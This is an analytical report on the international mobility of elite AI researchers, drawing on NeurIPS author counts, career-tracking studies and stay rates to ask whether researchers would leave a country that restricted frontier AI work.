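# Where elite AI researchers live and work, and whether they would move to continue restricted research

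## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The international mobility of AI researchers means the movement of machine learning scientists between the countries where they study and those where they work. Universities and companies compete for them across borders, and governments try to attract or keep them with visas, research money and tax breaks. The most sought-after employers include frontier laboratories, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models that are among the most capable of their time.

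Some people now want governments to restrict frontier AI work. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a ban on superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies made a milder request, asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. If governments did restrict this work, would researchers follow it to another country, stay at home and do something else, or decline to do it anywhere?

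### The claim and the case against it

A common objection to restricting frontier AI work in one country is that the country's best researchers would continue the work abroad, so the restriction would achieve little. Research flight here means the movement of researchers or projects to another country because their current country restricts the work.

In February 2025, OpenAI's *UK AI and Copyright Consultation Summary* told the British government that "AI researchers will likely flow from the UK into other countries" under a proposed copyright exception. The exception would let companies train AI on published material unless the owners opted out, and OpenAI wanted a broader one with no opt-out. OpenAI reasoned that investment in computing goes to countries whose rules encourage AI development, and that talent concentrates where companies train their models. The consultation had asked for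 figures where possible, but OpenAI gave none for how many researchers would leave. It was also lobbying for the rule it preferred, and a copyright rule is much less restrictive than a ban.

Nora Belrose applied similar reasoning to an outright halt in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). Belrose assumed that some Western countries would pause and others would not, and predicted a "brain drain of the least safety-conscious AI researchers" to laboratories headquartered outside the pausing countries. Some supporters of restriction also worry that work would move abroad. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* warns that US companies could get round a domestic ban on new data centres by building them in the United Arab Emirates or China.

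Anders Woodruff takes the opposite view in Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* (2026). To escape US control, a company would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, including its trained models. Woodruff argues that the president could stop most of this without asking Congress. Taking controlled chips out of the country counts as an export, so export rules could block it. A separate emergency powers law lets the president freeze assets and forbid transactions with foreigners when there is an unusual threat from abroad. A company that fled without its American assets would lose its banks, its investors and most of its computing power, and what its staff could remember would probably not be enough to compete.

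One reader of *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* objected that the US government was letting the chip designer Nvidia sell to China. Woodruff replied in the comments that chip sales keep profits and jobs in the United States, whereas a departing company takes them away. Woodruff also conceded that American staff can probably move abroad, including to foreign companies, but without the money, the intellectual property or enough chips.

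That concession narrows the disagreement considerably. Belrose is mostly talking about people and Woodruff about companies, and they could both be right, because researchers might leave while their project stays behind. They still disagree about how much of the work a person can take with them. Woodruff's argument also depends on powers that few other governments have. The United States can back a ban by threatening to cut off chip manufacturers from American equipment and software, but Britain and Canada could not make that threat.

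*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) gives a broader reply, treating talent flight as one of several costs of regulation that industry exaggerates. Abiri argues that clear, well-designed rules can attract investment, and cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford's argument that shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy law and restrictive immigration policy explain Europe's lag in technology far better than its digital rules do. This is a fair answer to OpenAI's complaint about copyright but a weaker one to Belrose, because even a clear ban can eliminate a researcher's job.

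Whether a restriction would "achieve little" also depends on its purpose. If the aim is to slow the work worldwide, a team that needs two years to rebuild abroad has still been delayed by two years. If foreign laboratories would have reached the same results anyway, the restriction might achieve little even if nobody moved. That is a serious objection to acting alone, but it is not about migration, so evidence about where researchers live cannot settle it.

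### Four conditions

For research flight to defeat a restriction in the way the claim describes, four things have to be true:

1. Researchers want the restricted work more than they want to stay.
2. They can lawfully leave, and another country will let them in.
3. The destination has a laboratory, computing power and colleagues.
4. Enough of them go to rebuild a team.

A researcher deciding whether to leave would weigh the forbidden work abroad against the best permitted work at home, along with a partner's job, children's schools, friends and language. A government can therefore change the decision by changing what it permits and pays for. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed a form of pacing in which the government would encourage companies to shift staff and computing power into safety research or new applications once automated AI research crossed a danger threshold. Someone who could keep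 a similar salary and the same colleagues under such a scheme would have less reason to leave than someone whose laboratory had closed. How well this would work is unknown. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, describes human expertise as a critical node for controlling AI development and lists how to keep experts away from dangerous frontier work as an open question.

A researcher who moves abroad needs permission from two governments, one to leave and one to enter. Governments can also restrict foreigners' access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The department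 withdrew it on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* finds that the administration has sent mixed signals about whether foreign staff can keep contributing to frontier work at US companies.

An order of this kind can both hinder and encourage research flight. A government that controls access to models can stop departing researchers from taking their work with them, but foreign employees who lose access have a new reason to leave.

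Such barriers affect some people more than others. In ChinaTechNews' *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026), an extract from an article by the Singapore broadcaster CNA, an analyst named Li suggests that elite researchers and founders may still have the contacts and money to cross borders, while students and mid-career engineers find it harder. If so, visa rules least hinder the people a restriction most concerns. Remote work could weaken the barrier further. Belrose points out that researchers in a pausing country might join a foreign laboratory without leaving home, in which case the project would still move abroad. To prevent that, a restriction would also have to cover work for foreign employers.

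Few countries could put such researchers to work. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that only a handful have the computing power, energy and technical talent to develop frontier systems. China is the obvious candidate outside the United States. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), opportunities to work at the forefront of AI there were quite limited five or ten years earlier, but Chinese companies and universities have since caught up rapidly. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories already have world-class talent but are held back by a shortage of computing power. Anthropic supports export controls on chips, so it has a stake in that diagnosis. If the diagnosis is right, another hundred excellent researchers would help a Chinese laboratory less than another hundred thousand chips would.

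The list of possible destinations could also grow within a few years, if countries that cannot host a frontier team today become able to. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that chip smuggling and advances in distributed training (splitting one training run across many smaller sites) could together let large projects continue on hardware that no government is tracking.

How many researchers must move depends heavily on where they are going. A new laboratory needs people who can run large clusters, prepare data, debug training runs and raise money, all at about the same time. A laboratory that already has most of those people may need only two or three newcomers who know how a rival solved a particular problem. Much of what they bring is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and seldom write down. Li calls it "the tacit layer" and expects it to stop moving when ordinary careers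 no longer cross borders. Redwood Research likewise doubts that remembered expertise could sustain a fleeing company. Neither measures this, and there is no agreed figure for how many people make a team.

The four conditions are correlated. A famous researcher who cares intensely about frontier work is also likely to get a visa, receive offers and persuade former colleagues to come. Multiplying four separate guesses would therefore understate the chance that a small, capable group leaves.

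### What one researcher might do

Faced with a restriction, a researcher could respond in four ways:

- Follow the work to a country that allows it.
- Stay and change topic, perhaps to safety research, to applications of existing models or to another field.
- Move for other reasons, such as a parent's illness, a better salary or a visa that has run out.
- Refuse, which means declining to do a kind of work at some personal cost, wherever it is offered.

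An outside observer can easily confuse these responses. Someone who leaves the month after a ban may have accepted the foreign job the previous year, and counting that move as research flight would overstate the ban's effect. Someone who stays and switches to medical imaging may object to frontier AI, or may just dislike moving and would return to the old work as soon as the law allowed. The difference matters for policy because a high enough foreign salary might tempt the reluctant mover but should not tempt the objector. Some people will also combine responses, for instance by staying for two years to see whether the restriction lasts.

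### The usual career and its border crossings

Most of the studies define an elite researcher as someone with a paper accepted at NeurIPS, a highly selective machine learning conference. These researchers usually start with a first degree in computer science, mathematics or a related subject, most often in the country where they grew up. They then spend four to six years on a doctorate, commonly with summer internships at companies. After the doctorate they take a job at a university or an industrial laboratory, sometimes following a short research post.

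Researchers change country mainly between stages of this path. The greatest opportunity to move comes between the first degree and the doctorate, when students are young, own little and apply to universities in several countries at once. Whether they move then depends heavily on admissions, scholarships and student visas. Another opportunity comes at the end of the doctorate, when job offers, pay and work permits matter more. Later moves usually require a stronger reason, such as a senior post, a new company, trouble with immigration status or a wish to go home. A returnee is a researcher who studied or worked abroad and then went back to their country of origin.

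A sudden ban on frontier work would most affect people who are past both early opportunities to move. They have jobs, and often mortgages and families. Evidence about where 22-year-olds choose to study may be of little use in predicting what these people would do, though it is very useful for predicting who will be available to the laboratories in ten years.

In this literature, "country of origin" means the country where a person earned their first degree, because data on researchers rarely include nationality. A Chinese citizen who went to college in Michigan counts as American. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a count of NeurIPS authors, uses this definition.

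### Measuring movement

A stock is the number of people in a place on one date, and a flow is the number who move during a period. A country's stock can grow even when more researchers leave than arrive, as an invented example shows. Country A starts the year with 1,000 elite researchers and Country B with 500. During the year, 60 move from A to B and 20 move from B to A. A's universities also produce 90 new elite researchers while 10 older ones retire, and B produces 10 while 70 retire. A ends the year with 1,040 and B with 480, although B gained 40 researchers from A through migration.

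| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at the start | 1,000 | 500 |
| Arrivals from the other country | +20 | +60 |
| Departures to the other country | −60 | −20 |
| New researchers trained at home | +90 | +10 |
| Retirements | −10 | −70 |
| Stock at the end | 1,040 | 480 |

Country A lost a net 40 people to Country B but finished the year with 40 more than it had at the start. Country B gained from the exchange but still ended the year smaller. A newspaper could truthfully report either that talent is leaving A or that A is pulling ahead. For research flight, the flow between countries matters more than the total in each, but even the flow is not detailed enough if the 60 people who left include all of one important team.

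Two rates describe how well a country keeps people. The retention rate is the share of researchers with a first degree from a country who now work there. The stay rate is the share of a country's foreign graduates who are still there a stated number of years after their degree. Retention can rise because fewer people leave or because more come back, and it is impossible to tell which from the rate alone.

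Evidence about motives comes from stated preferences, which are what people say in surveys they would do, and revealed preferences, which are what they are observed doing. Researchers can ask people about a ban that has never happened, but saying you would move to another continent is much easier than moving. People who did move accepted that difficulty, but nearly all of them moved while frontier work was legal at home, so their moves reflect pay, visas and colleagues more than any wish to escape a prohibition.

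A natural experiment is a change in rules that affects some people and not others, which lets analysts compare the two groups and separate causes that a simple count cannot distinguish. If a government eases visas for engineers but not for economists, and more engineers then stay, the visa change is a likely reason, provided the two groups had behaved alike beforehand. Most such changes concern who may enter a country or how much tax people pay, so applying the results to a ban on the research itself requires a further inference.

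Each kind of evidence bears on a different part of the claim. Counts of conference authors show where elite researchers are and, roughly, where they began. Career histories show when individuals moved and in what order. Company decisions about where to open laboratories, and whether staff moved with them, help show where researchers might go and how large their team might be. Refusals show that some people will make sacrifices to avoid certain work, but not how common such people are. No study has observed AI researchers under a national ban on frontier work. The closest comparison is the 2001 United States limits on federal money for embryonic stem cell research, which left the work legal and privately funded laboratories free to continue.

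## Counts of conference authors by country

Most published figures on where elite AI researchers live come from the author lists of one conference, NeurIPS. MacroPolo, a think tank within the Paulson Institute, counted NeurIPS authors by country for 2018, 2019 and 2022, then closed in 2025. Carnegie China, part of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, extended the counts to 2025 and found that more of that year's authors worked in China than in the United States.

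### How the counts work

The analysts choose some authors from the list of accepted papers. They look up where each one earned a first degree, went to graduate school and works now, and calculate each country's share.

MacroPolo's *Chinese AI Talent in Six Charts* (2019) estimated that 955 of the 3,824 authors at the 2018 conference, about a quarter, were Chinese-born. MacroPolo identified 1,087 authors with Chinese surnames, researched the careers of 69 picked at random, and scaled up the result. The margin of error was nearly eight percentage points either way. For the 2019 conference, MacroPolo used a sample of 675 authors from all countries. In a random sample of that size, a share of 59% would have a margin of error of almost four points either way.

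Carnegie's study was much larger. NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers in 2025, with 25,677 authors. Carnegie traced 10,280 of these authors, according to 凤凰网's *美媒：全球近六成顶尖AI人才本科出自中国，41%最终留在中国工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on a *Washington Post* article by Damien Ma, who wrote the study with Binyi Yang. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career histories come from OpenReview, the conference's submission website. Researchers enter their own histories there. Carnegie's team processed them with AI coding tools, and people checked the results.

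### Results from 2019 to 2025

MacroPolo's *America's Got AI Talent* (2020) found that American institutions employed nearly 60% of elite researchers in 2019, compared with 10.6% for China and 10.2% for Europe. In 2025 China led with 41%, ahead of the United States at 34%. Where the table below gives two figures, the published sources differ.

| | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in the United States | 59% | 42% or 46% | 34% |
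| Work in China | 11% | 28% or 27% | 41% |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% or 46% | 57% |
| China's retention rate | 34% or 37% | 57% | 69% |

The sources disagree most about the US share in 2022. The New York Times' *In One Key Artificial Intelligence Metric, China Pulls Ahead of the U.S* (2024) and Sheehan and Zhuang's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) both reported about 42%, using MacroPolo's research. Sheehan had worked on the first edition of that research. The Carnegie Endowment gives 46% for the same year, although it says it used the same method.

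The reason for the difference is unclear, but the counts may have assigned people to countries differently. MacroPolo placed some researchers by their employer's headquarters and others by their physical location. Under a headquarters rule, someone at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing counts as working for an American institution. Switching from location to headquarters would raise the US share and lower China's, as observed, but this explanation is a guess.

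MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) also gives 42% as the share of elite researchers who worked outside their country of origin in 2022, which is a separate measure from the US share. The US share fell by either 8 or 12 percentage points over the next three years, depending on which 2022 figure is right. This uncertainty does not affect China's lead in 2025.

China's lead over the United States depends on the authors whom Carnegie could not trace. The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* gives the 2025 shares as 40.6% for China and 34.2% for the United States, a gap of 6.4 points. Carnegie traced about 40% of all authors, so the United States would be ahead overall if it led by more than about 4.3 points among the other 60%. There is no particular reason to expect a difference that large. The 2022 edition drew a random sample, while the 2025 edition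 needed people with full career histories, so comparisons between the two are less reliable than the size of the new sample suggests.

The share of elite researchers with Chinese first degrees who work in China rose from about a third in 2019 to 57% in 2022 and 69% in 2025. The 57% figure seems to have been calculated later, since Sheehan and Zhuang note that the 2022 edition gave no figure. Carnegie attributes the latest increase to plentiful jobs in China's AI industry and tighter US visa rules.

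The United States still retains a larger share of its own graduates than any other country or region, at 89%. South Korea retains 77% and Europe 60%. KAIST, a science and technology university in South Korea, rose twelve places to third in Carnegie's ranking of institutions, behind Peking University and Tsinghua University. Google ranked first in 2022. The National University of Singapore climbed from 25th to 13th, and Nanyang Technological University, also in Singapore, from 29th to 16th. ETH Zurich and Oxford fell out of the ranking, though Europe's share of the jobs rose slightly.

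India retained almost none of its elite researchers in 2019 and about a fifth in 2022, according to MacroPolo. By 2025 its share of the world's elite researchers had fallen by two percentage points, and a smaller share of its graduates worked in the United States.

### Home-grown and imported researchers

Multiplying a country's share of first degrees by its retention rate gives the share of all elite researchers who earned their first degree in that country and now work there. Subtracting that from the country's total share of elite researchers gives the share who came from elsewhere.

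In 2025, 57% of elite researchers had taken their first degree in China, and 69% of those worked there, which is about 39% of elite researchers worldwide. In total, 41% worked in China, so only one or two in every hundred elite researchers worldwide were working there with a first degree from another country. For the United States, 13% had taken their first degree there and 89% of those worked there, which is about 12% of elite researchers worldwide. In total, 34% worked in the United States, so about two thirds of the elite researchers there had taken their first degree abroad.

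KrASIA, an Asian technology news site, reports that 38% of elite researchers at US organisations in 2022 had graduated from Chinese universities. Carnegie found that this share had risen by four percentage points by 2025. If both sources measured the share in the same way, about 42% of these researchers now have a first degree from a Chinese university, compared with about a third who have one from an American university.

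China's group is home-grown only in the sense that its members went to college there, since the retention rate also counts returnees.

The same multiplication separates the two reasons for China's rise. In 2022, 46% times 57% gave about 26%, so the home-grown group grew by about 13 points in three years. Two things changed at once: China's share of first degrees went up by 11 points and its retention rate by 12. To divide the growth fairly, each change can be multiplied by the average of the other quantity over the two years:

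- More graduates: 11 points × 63% average retention = about 6.9 points.
- Higher retention: 12 points × 51.5% average share of graduates = about 6.2 points.

Roughly half of China's gain came from producing a larger share of the world's elite researchers, and half from keeping more of them. This split is arithmetic, and the two changes may have a common cause. For instance, a good domestic doctoral programme gives students a reason to stay and also makes them more likely to publish a NeurIPS paper.

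For research flight, the small number of foreign researchers in China matters more than China's overall lead. Two thirds of the researchers in the United States have already changed countries for study or work, but hardly any researchers from elsewhere have chosen China. If the United States banned frontier work and China did not, past behaviour suggests that researchers with Chinese first degrees would be the most likely to go to China. That group is large, though, and the counts don't show how many of them would want to return.

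### What "net gain" and "30 to 1" mean

The Carnegie Endowment reports that the United States had a "net gain" of 2,145 researchers in 2025 and China a net loss of 1,729. Each figure is the difference between the number of researchers who work in the country and the number who earned their first degree there, so it does not measure migration during that year.

The published shares are enough to check this:

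| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Traced researchers who work there | 34.2% of 10,280 = 3,516 | 40.6% of 10,280 = 4,174 |
| Traced researchers with a first degree from there | 13% of 10,280 = 1,336 | 57% of 10,280 = 5,860 |
| Difference | +2,180 | −1,686 |
| Carnegie's "net gain" | +2,145 | −1,729 |

The discrepancies are small enough to be due to rounding. Someone who moved from Shanghai to Stanford in 1995 and stayed there adds one to the American gain and one to the Chinese loss, as does someone who made the move last year. China could therefore have gained researchers from the United States during 2025 and still have had a large "net loss". The numbers also cover only the authors whom Carnegie traced, so they are not totals even for the conference.

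News outlets have had more trouble with Carnegie's other headline figure, a "balance of talent flows" between China and the United States of 30 to 1, down from 46 to 1 in 2022. The summary line of The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) describes this as one person in China making "the opposite journey" for every 30 Chinese researchers in the United States. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) goes further and says one researcher makes "the reverse move from the United States to China" for every 30.

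The 30-to-1 ratio compares researchers of Chinese origin in the United States with researchers of US origin in China, as Carnegie's note on the 2022 figure (46 to 1) makes clear. A reader of either report could easily conclude that only one Chinese researcher comes back for every 30 who go to America, but a returnee with a Chinese first degree is counted on neither side of the ratio. If half the Chinese researchers in America went home, the ratio would drop to 15 to 1, because only the first number would change.

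The number of researchers in China with American first degrees is also tiny. If 42% of the 3,516 traced researchers in the United States have Chinese first degrees, that is about 1,480 people, and a ratio of 30 to 1 implies about 50 in the other group. Some of the 50 may be Chinese citizens who went to college in the United States. The 2022 sample was much smaller. If it was about the size of the 2019 sample, the 46 to 1 ratio would be based on only two or three people in China, and the fall to 30 to 1 could easily be chance.

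Carnegie says America "remains a magnet" for Chinese talent, and the four-point rise in the share of the US group with Chinese degrees supports this. IANS reports the rise as an increase in the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States, but that is a different quantity, and it must have fallen. In 2019, 56% of elite researchers with Chinese first degrees were in the United States. By 2025, 69% were in China, so at most 31% could have been in the United States. Chinese researchers make up more of the American group because they make up more of the whole field, even though a smaller proportion of them now works in the United States.

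### A change in shares without an exodus

A fall from 59% to 34% does not necessarily mean that people left, as a calculation MacroPolo made in 2020 shows. MacroPolo supposed that the United States cancelled the visas and immigration status of every elite researcher of Chinese origin, and that they all went back to China. The United States would have lost 29% of its elite researchers, and China's number would have more than doubled.

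If every Chinese researcher in America had gone home in 2019, the US share would have fallen from 59% to about 42%, and China's would have risen from 11% to about 28%. Sheehan and Zhuang give those same shares for 2022. But 87 of the 100 Chinese-origin researchers at US institutions in the 2019 sample were still at US institutions in 2025. The shares changed mainly because of new authors, a large proportion of whom were in China.

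NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, 2,671 in 2022 and 5,823 in 2025. If the number of authors grew at the same rate as the number of papers, the US group grew by at least 60% between 2022 and 2025 even as its share fell, while the Chinese group more than tripled. A government worried about losing a race might care most about the shares, but absolute numbers matter more for research flight, and there is no sign in them that elite researchers as a group have been leaving the United States.

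MacroPolo's hypothetical expulsion is also the closest these counts come to estimating the effect of a sudden restriction. It gives an upper bound on how many researchers would move to any one country, because it assumes that everyone affected goes to the same place. Under a real ban on frontier work, many researchers could legally stay and do something else, and those who left could choose among several countries.

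### How selective the group is

Anyone named as an author on a NeurIPS paper counts as elite, whether they lead a famous laboratory or helped with one experiment. The group had more than 25,000 people in 2025, several times as many as in 2018. MacroPolo argued in 2023 that the conference remained a good proxy for roughly the top 20% of researchers, since it still rejected about three quarters of submissions. But if submissions grow, a stable acceptance rate keeps the standard stable only if the new papers are about as good as the earlier ones.

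China's lead over the United States is much smaller among NeurIPS authors than among AI researchers overall. Digital Science, a research data company, counts 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, 凤凰网 reports. That is a ratio of more than three to one, compared with about 1.2 to 1 among NeurIPS authors.

In the older evidence, the United States leads among the very top researchers. MacroPolo also looked at the 113 authors whose papers the conference chose for a spoken presentation in 2018. Ten were Chinese-born, all either working at US institutions or about to join them. In 2022 the United States was still by a wide margin the leading workplace for the top 2% of researchers. That may no longer hold, because China was gaining quickly and Carnegie's count came three conferences later. Still, a restriction on frontier work would affect hundreds or thousands of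 people at a few companies, who probably resemble the top 2% more than the full list of authors.

### Students and The Economist's count

Doctoral students write a large share of machine learning papers. MacroPolo's first edition included current graduate students in its figures for US institutions, and Carnegie used the same method. Some of the people counted as working in a country are therefore students who have not yet looked for a job.

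The Economist carried out a separate analysis of the 2025 conference for *China’s lead in the battle for AI talent*. City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports that the analysis found nearly half of China's researchers were still in education, compared with around 30% in the West.

Applying those proportions to Carnegie's shares removes China's lead, since about 21% of all elite researchers would have jobs in China and about 24% in the United States. This estimate is rough because it mixes two different counts and treats the United States as typical of the West, but it suggests that China's lead in 2025 was largely in students. The difference matters for judging where an experienced team could form next year, though it offers the United States limited comfort because students are the future workforce.

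In other respects The Economist's results are close to Carnegie's:

| 2025 conference | Carnegie China | The Economist |
|---|---|---|
| First degree from China | 57% | 51% |
| Work or study in China | 41% | about 37% |
| China's retention rate | 69% | nearly 70% |

The Economist's figures are a few points lower on the first two measures, perhaps because it chose the authors or traced their histories differently. Multiplying its figures in the same way gives 51% times 70%, or nearly 36%, out of a total of 37%, so China's group is again almost entirely home-grown. The Economist also found that nine of the ten colleges producing the most authors were Chinese. Tsinghua accounted for 4% and MIT, the leading American university, for 1%. Because two separate teams got similar results, a gross error in either count is unlikely. Their agreement does not rule out weaknesses that both counts share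 because they use the same conference.

Many of these students have yet to decide where to live. *China AI Atlas*, an early version of a database built from OpenReview profiles, groups Chinese-affiliated researchers by the year in which they appear to have finished a doctorate. It has 16 people in its 2000 group, 164 in its 2015 group and 1,480 in its 2025 group. Among those who studied abroad, a meaningful number from the older groups have returned, while those in the younger groups are often still in a first job or a short research post. When most of a sample is this young, the share living abroad at one date does not reliably predict the share who will stay.

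### Researchers who do not publish

Counts of conference authors include only people who publish, and frontier laboratories keep much of their most valuable work secret. An engineer who works out how to keep a huge training run stable may never write a paper about it. A prolific academic who joins such a laboratory can disappear from the count without leaving the country. Google's fall from first place in Carnegie's ranking might therefore partly reflect a change in what Google publishes.

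Since the companies with the strongest models are mostly American, this gap probably makes the US share look smaller than it is. The size of the effect is unknown.

The few available figures on staff at frontier laboratories differ from the conference figures and from each other. 凤凰网 cites a leaked list on which half of the original members of Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China. It also cites an analysis by The Economist in which 15% of the people credited on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese university. Among NeurIPS authors in the United States, the figure is about 42%. The GPT-5 credits may include many people who are not researchers, and the Meta list covers one small team in its first weeks. But if the Chinese-trained share can range from 15% to 50% between two American companies, the average for conference authors is a poor guide to how many people at a particular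 laboratory might have another country to move to.

### First degrees and the delay behind policy

MacroPolo at first looked for a better indicator of nationality than the country of a person's first degree. Its 2018 count used the location of the person's high school when it could find it, and otherwise that of their college. Fei-Fei Li, who co-founded the AI company World Labs, grew up in Sichuan and went to college at Princeton, so the first-degree rule counts her as American. MacroPolo thought such cases might cause a slight undercount of Chinese researchers.

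Kaiming He's career shows that the rules for assigning workplaces to countries can also mislead. He studied at Tsinghua, took a doctorate in Hong Kong and joined Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing, where he and his colleagues published ResNet, a neural network design. The ResNet paper became the most cited research paper of the century, according to a count by *Nature*. Under the headquarters rule, he counted toward the American total while living and working in Beijing. He is now a professor at MIT and also works for Google DeepMind. A table of conference authors cannot show whether Microsoft's Beijing staff would count as American if a US ban closed the company's frontier projects, because that would depend on the wording of the law.

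Finally, the counts lag well behind events. MacroPolo warned in 2019 that its data might be "a lagging indicator", since visa restrictions and prosecutions of Chinese-born scientists were only beginning to affect people's choices. Carnegie's results, published in September 2026, describe authors at a conference in December 2025. A fourth-year doctoral student among them chose which country to study in in about 2021. The effect of US policy in 2025 and 2026 on where students go will mostly appear in counts from the end of the decade.

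## Studies that follow individual careers

Career studies take a list of named researchers and check where each one works some years later, so they can detect departures that a country's overall share of researchers doesn't reveal. Most are much smaller than the conference counts, and their results depend heavily on how the analysts chose the people. A study of Chinese researchers in the United States found that one in ten had gone to work in China. A study of people who wrote papers at a Chinese company found that most of those with American experience had returned to China.

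### One hundred researchers, six years later

Sheehan and Zhuang returned to MacroPolo's sample of 675 authors from the 2019 conference. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and were doing research at a US institution at the time. Six years later, 87 were still at US institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone to institutions in other countries.

Forty-one of the 87 researchers now work for companies, 40 are professors, and six are finishing doctorates or in short research posts. More than half of the 41 work for seven large firms (Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla). Three of the 87 founded startups. Many moved from universities into industry without changing country. Five of the ten who went to China became professors at leading universities, two founded companies, and two took senior posts at big technology companies.

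Ten departures to China in six years is about 1.7% of the group a year, or about 2.3% including the three who went elsewhere. With a sample of 100, the true share who went to China was probably between 4% and 16%, or roughly 0.7% to 2.9% a year.

Even at the top of that range, 2.9% a year, the group would take more than 20 years to shrink by half. For a ban to drive out half the group in two years, the yearly rate would have to reach about 29%, about 17 times the rate Sheehan and Zhuang observed. Their data can't rule that out, because these researchers were free to do frontier work in the United States throughout. But most of them stayed through six years that included a pandemic, tighter visa rules and investigations of Chinese scientists. Sheehan told Nikkei Asia, in an article that KrASIA republished, that it was "honestly quite surprising" how well the United States had kept these researchers.

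The study compares only two dates, so it counts anyone who left in 2021 and came back in 2024 as having stayed. It also records institutions rather than locations, so it might count an employee of an American company's Beijing laboratory as having stayed too. It leaves out people who never came to America, and Sheehan and Zhuang suspect that this group now includes more of the best Chinese students.

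### Stay rates of doctoral graduates

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) followed a larger and earlier group for its report *Keeping Top AI Talent in the United States*. It collected the career histories of 2,000 people who had recently earned AI doctorates at US universities. About 90% of the international graduates took a first job in the United States, and more than 80% were still there after five years. The five-year stay rate was above 90% for graduates from China, India, Iran and Taiwan, and about 75% for Europeans. For Chinese graduates it was 91%, according to a *Foreign Policy* article that CSET quotes.

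The 91% figure comes from data that CSET dates to 2018 and earlier, so people with a full five-year record had finished their doctorates by about 2013, when China had few jobs at the forefront of AI. Europeans had the lowest stay rate, perhaps because many had good jobs and an easy life to go back to. If so, the Chinese rate could fall as jobs in China improve, even if nothing changes in the United States.

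CSET also found that graduates stayed mainly for professional reasons, while immigration trouble and cultural factors led others to leave. A ban on frontier work would weaken the professional reasons for staying, at least for graduates who want to do that work. Most of those who left went to US allies and partners such as Britain, Canada, Singapore and South Korea, and fewer than a fifth went to China.

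Remco Zwetsloot, who led the research, explained in Good Authority, a political science publication, why people believed the exodus was much larger. China's education ministry reported that eight students came home in 2018 for every ten who went abroad. That figure covers every destination country, subject and level of degree, so it is almost useless for estimating how many people with AI doctorates leave the United States. Doctorates make up only 5% of the AI degrees that international students earn there. Master's degrees make up 79%, and nobody had good data on how many of those graduates stay. A Pentagon unit went further in a 2018 report, wrongly claiming that "nearly all" Chinese graduate students in science and engineering left after their degrees.

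Zwetsloot also cites surveys in which about 10% of Chinese computer science PhD graduates each year from 2005 to 2018 said they planned to leave, close to the 9% of Chinese AI graduates who had left after five years. The groups differ slightly, but the similar rates suggest that new graduates predict their own moves fairly well when the decision is ordinary and imminent.

More recent figures come from Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave*. They used machine learning to match about 800,000 science and engineering dissertations from US universities between 1980 and 2019 to their authors' later publications. They counted someone as having left after two consecutive years of publishing mainly from foreign addresses. When they checked this rule against self-reported career histories, about 85% of the moves it detected were real, and it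 detected about 80% of the real moves.

About 10% of graduates left within five years, 20% within ten and 25% within 15. Of those who wrote dissertations on AI, 20% to 30% left within 15 years. The rates for science and engineering as a whole have been stable for decades. The figures include 2019 graduates, whom the team could follow to 2024.

The dissertation records do not give nationality, so these percentages include Americans, and there is no newer equivalent of CSET's 91% for Chinese graduates. In every graduating year, the number of people who left within five years equaled about a quarter of the number of foreign graduates, and the number who left within 15 years equaled about half. Some of those who left were American, so these fractions are rough upper limits on the proportion of foreign graduates who left. Even so, a five-year stay rate clearly overstates how many people have settled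 for good.

Converting the studies to yearly rates makes them easier to compare:

| Group | Period | Share who left the US | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI doctorates | 5 years, data to 2018 | 9% | 1.9% |
| All international AI doctorates | 5 years, data to 2018 | under 20% | under 4.4% |
| Chinese-origin NeurIPS authors | 2019 to 2025 | 13% | 2.3% |
| All science and engineering doctorates, Americans included | 5 years | 10% | 2.1% |
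| All science and engineering doctorates, Americans included | 15 years | 25% | 1.9% |

The two Chinese groups left at 1.9% and 2.3% a year, a difference well within the margin of error, so there is no clear sign that Chinese AI researchers already in America have been leaving faster since 2018. The comparison could still hide a modest rise, because CSET followed new graduates, who move easily, while the 100 NeurIPS authors included people well into their careers, who probably move less.

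The evidence is least certain for the newest graduates, because none of them has a five-year record yet. A doctoral student at the University of Texas told Nikkei Asia that about 30% of the AI researchers around them return to China. That is one person's impression of some friends and colleagues, but if it is typical, the return rate has risen considerably.

### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company whose R1 model, released in January 2025, surprised many people who had thought American laboratories were far ahead. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), written for the Hoover Institution and Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, traces the careers of the researchers who wrote the company's first five papers. A June 2026 update from the Hoover Institution added two more papers.

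| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known institutions | 201 | 271 |
| Worked or studied only in China | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Ever had a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

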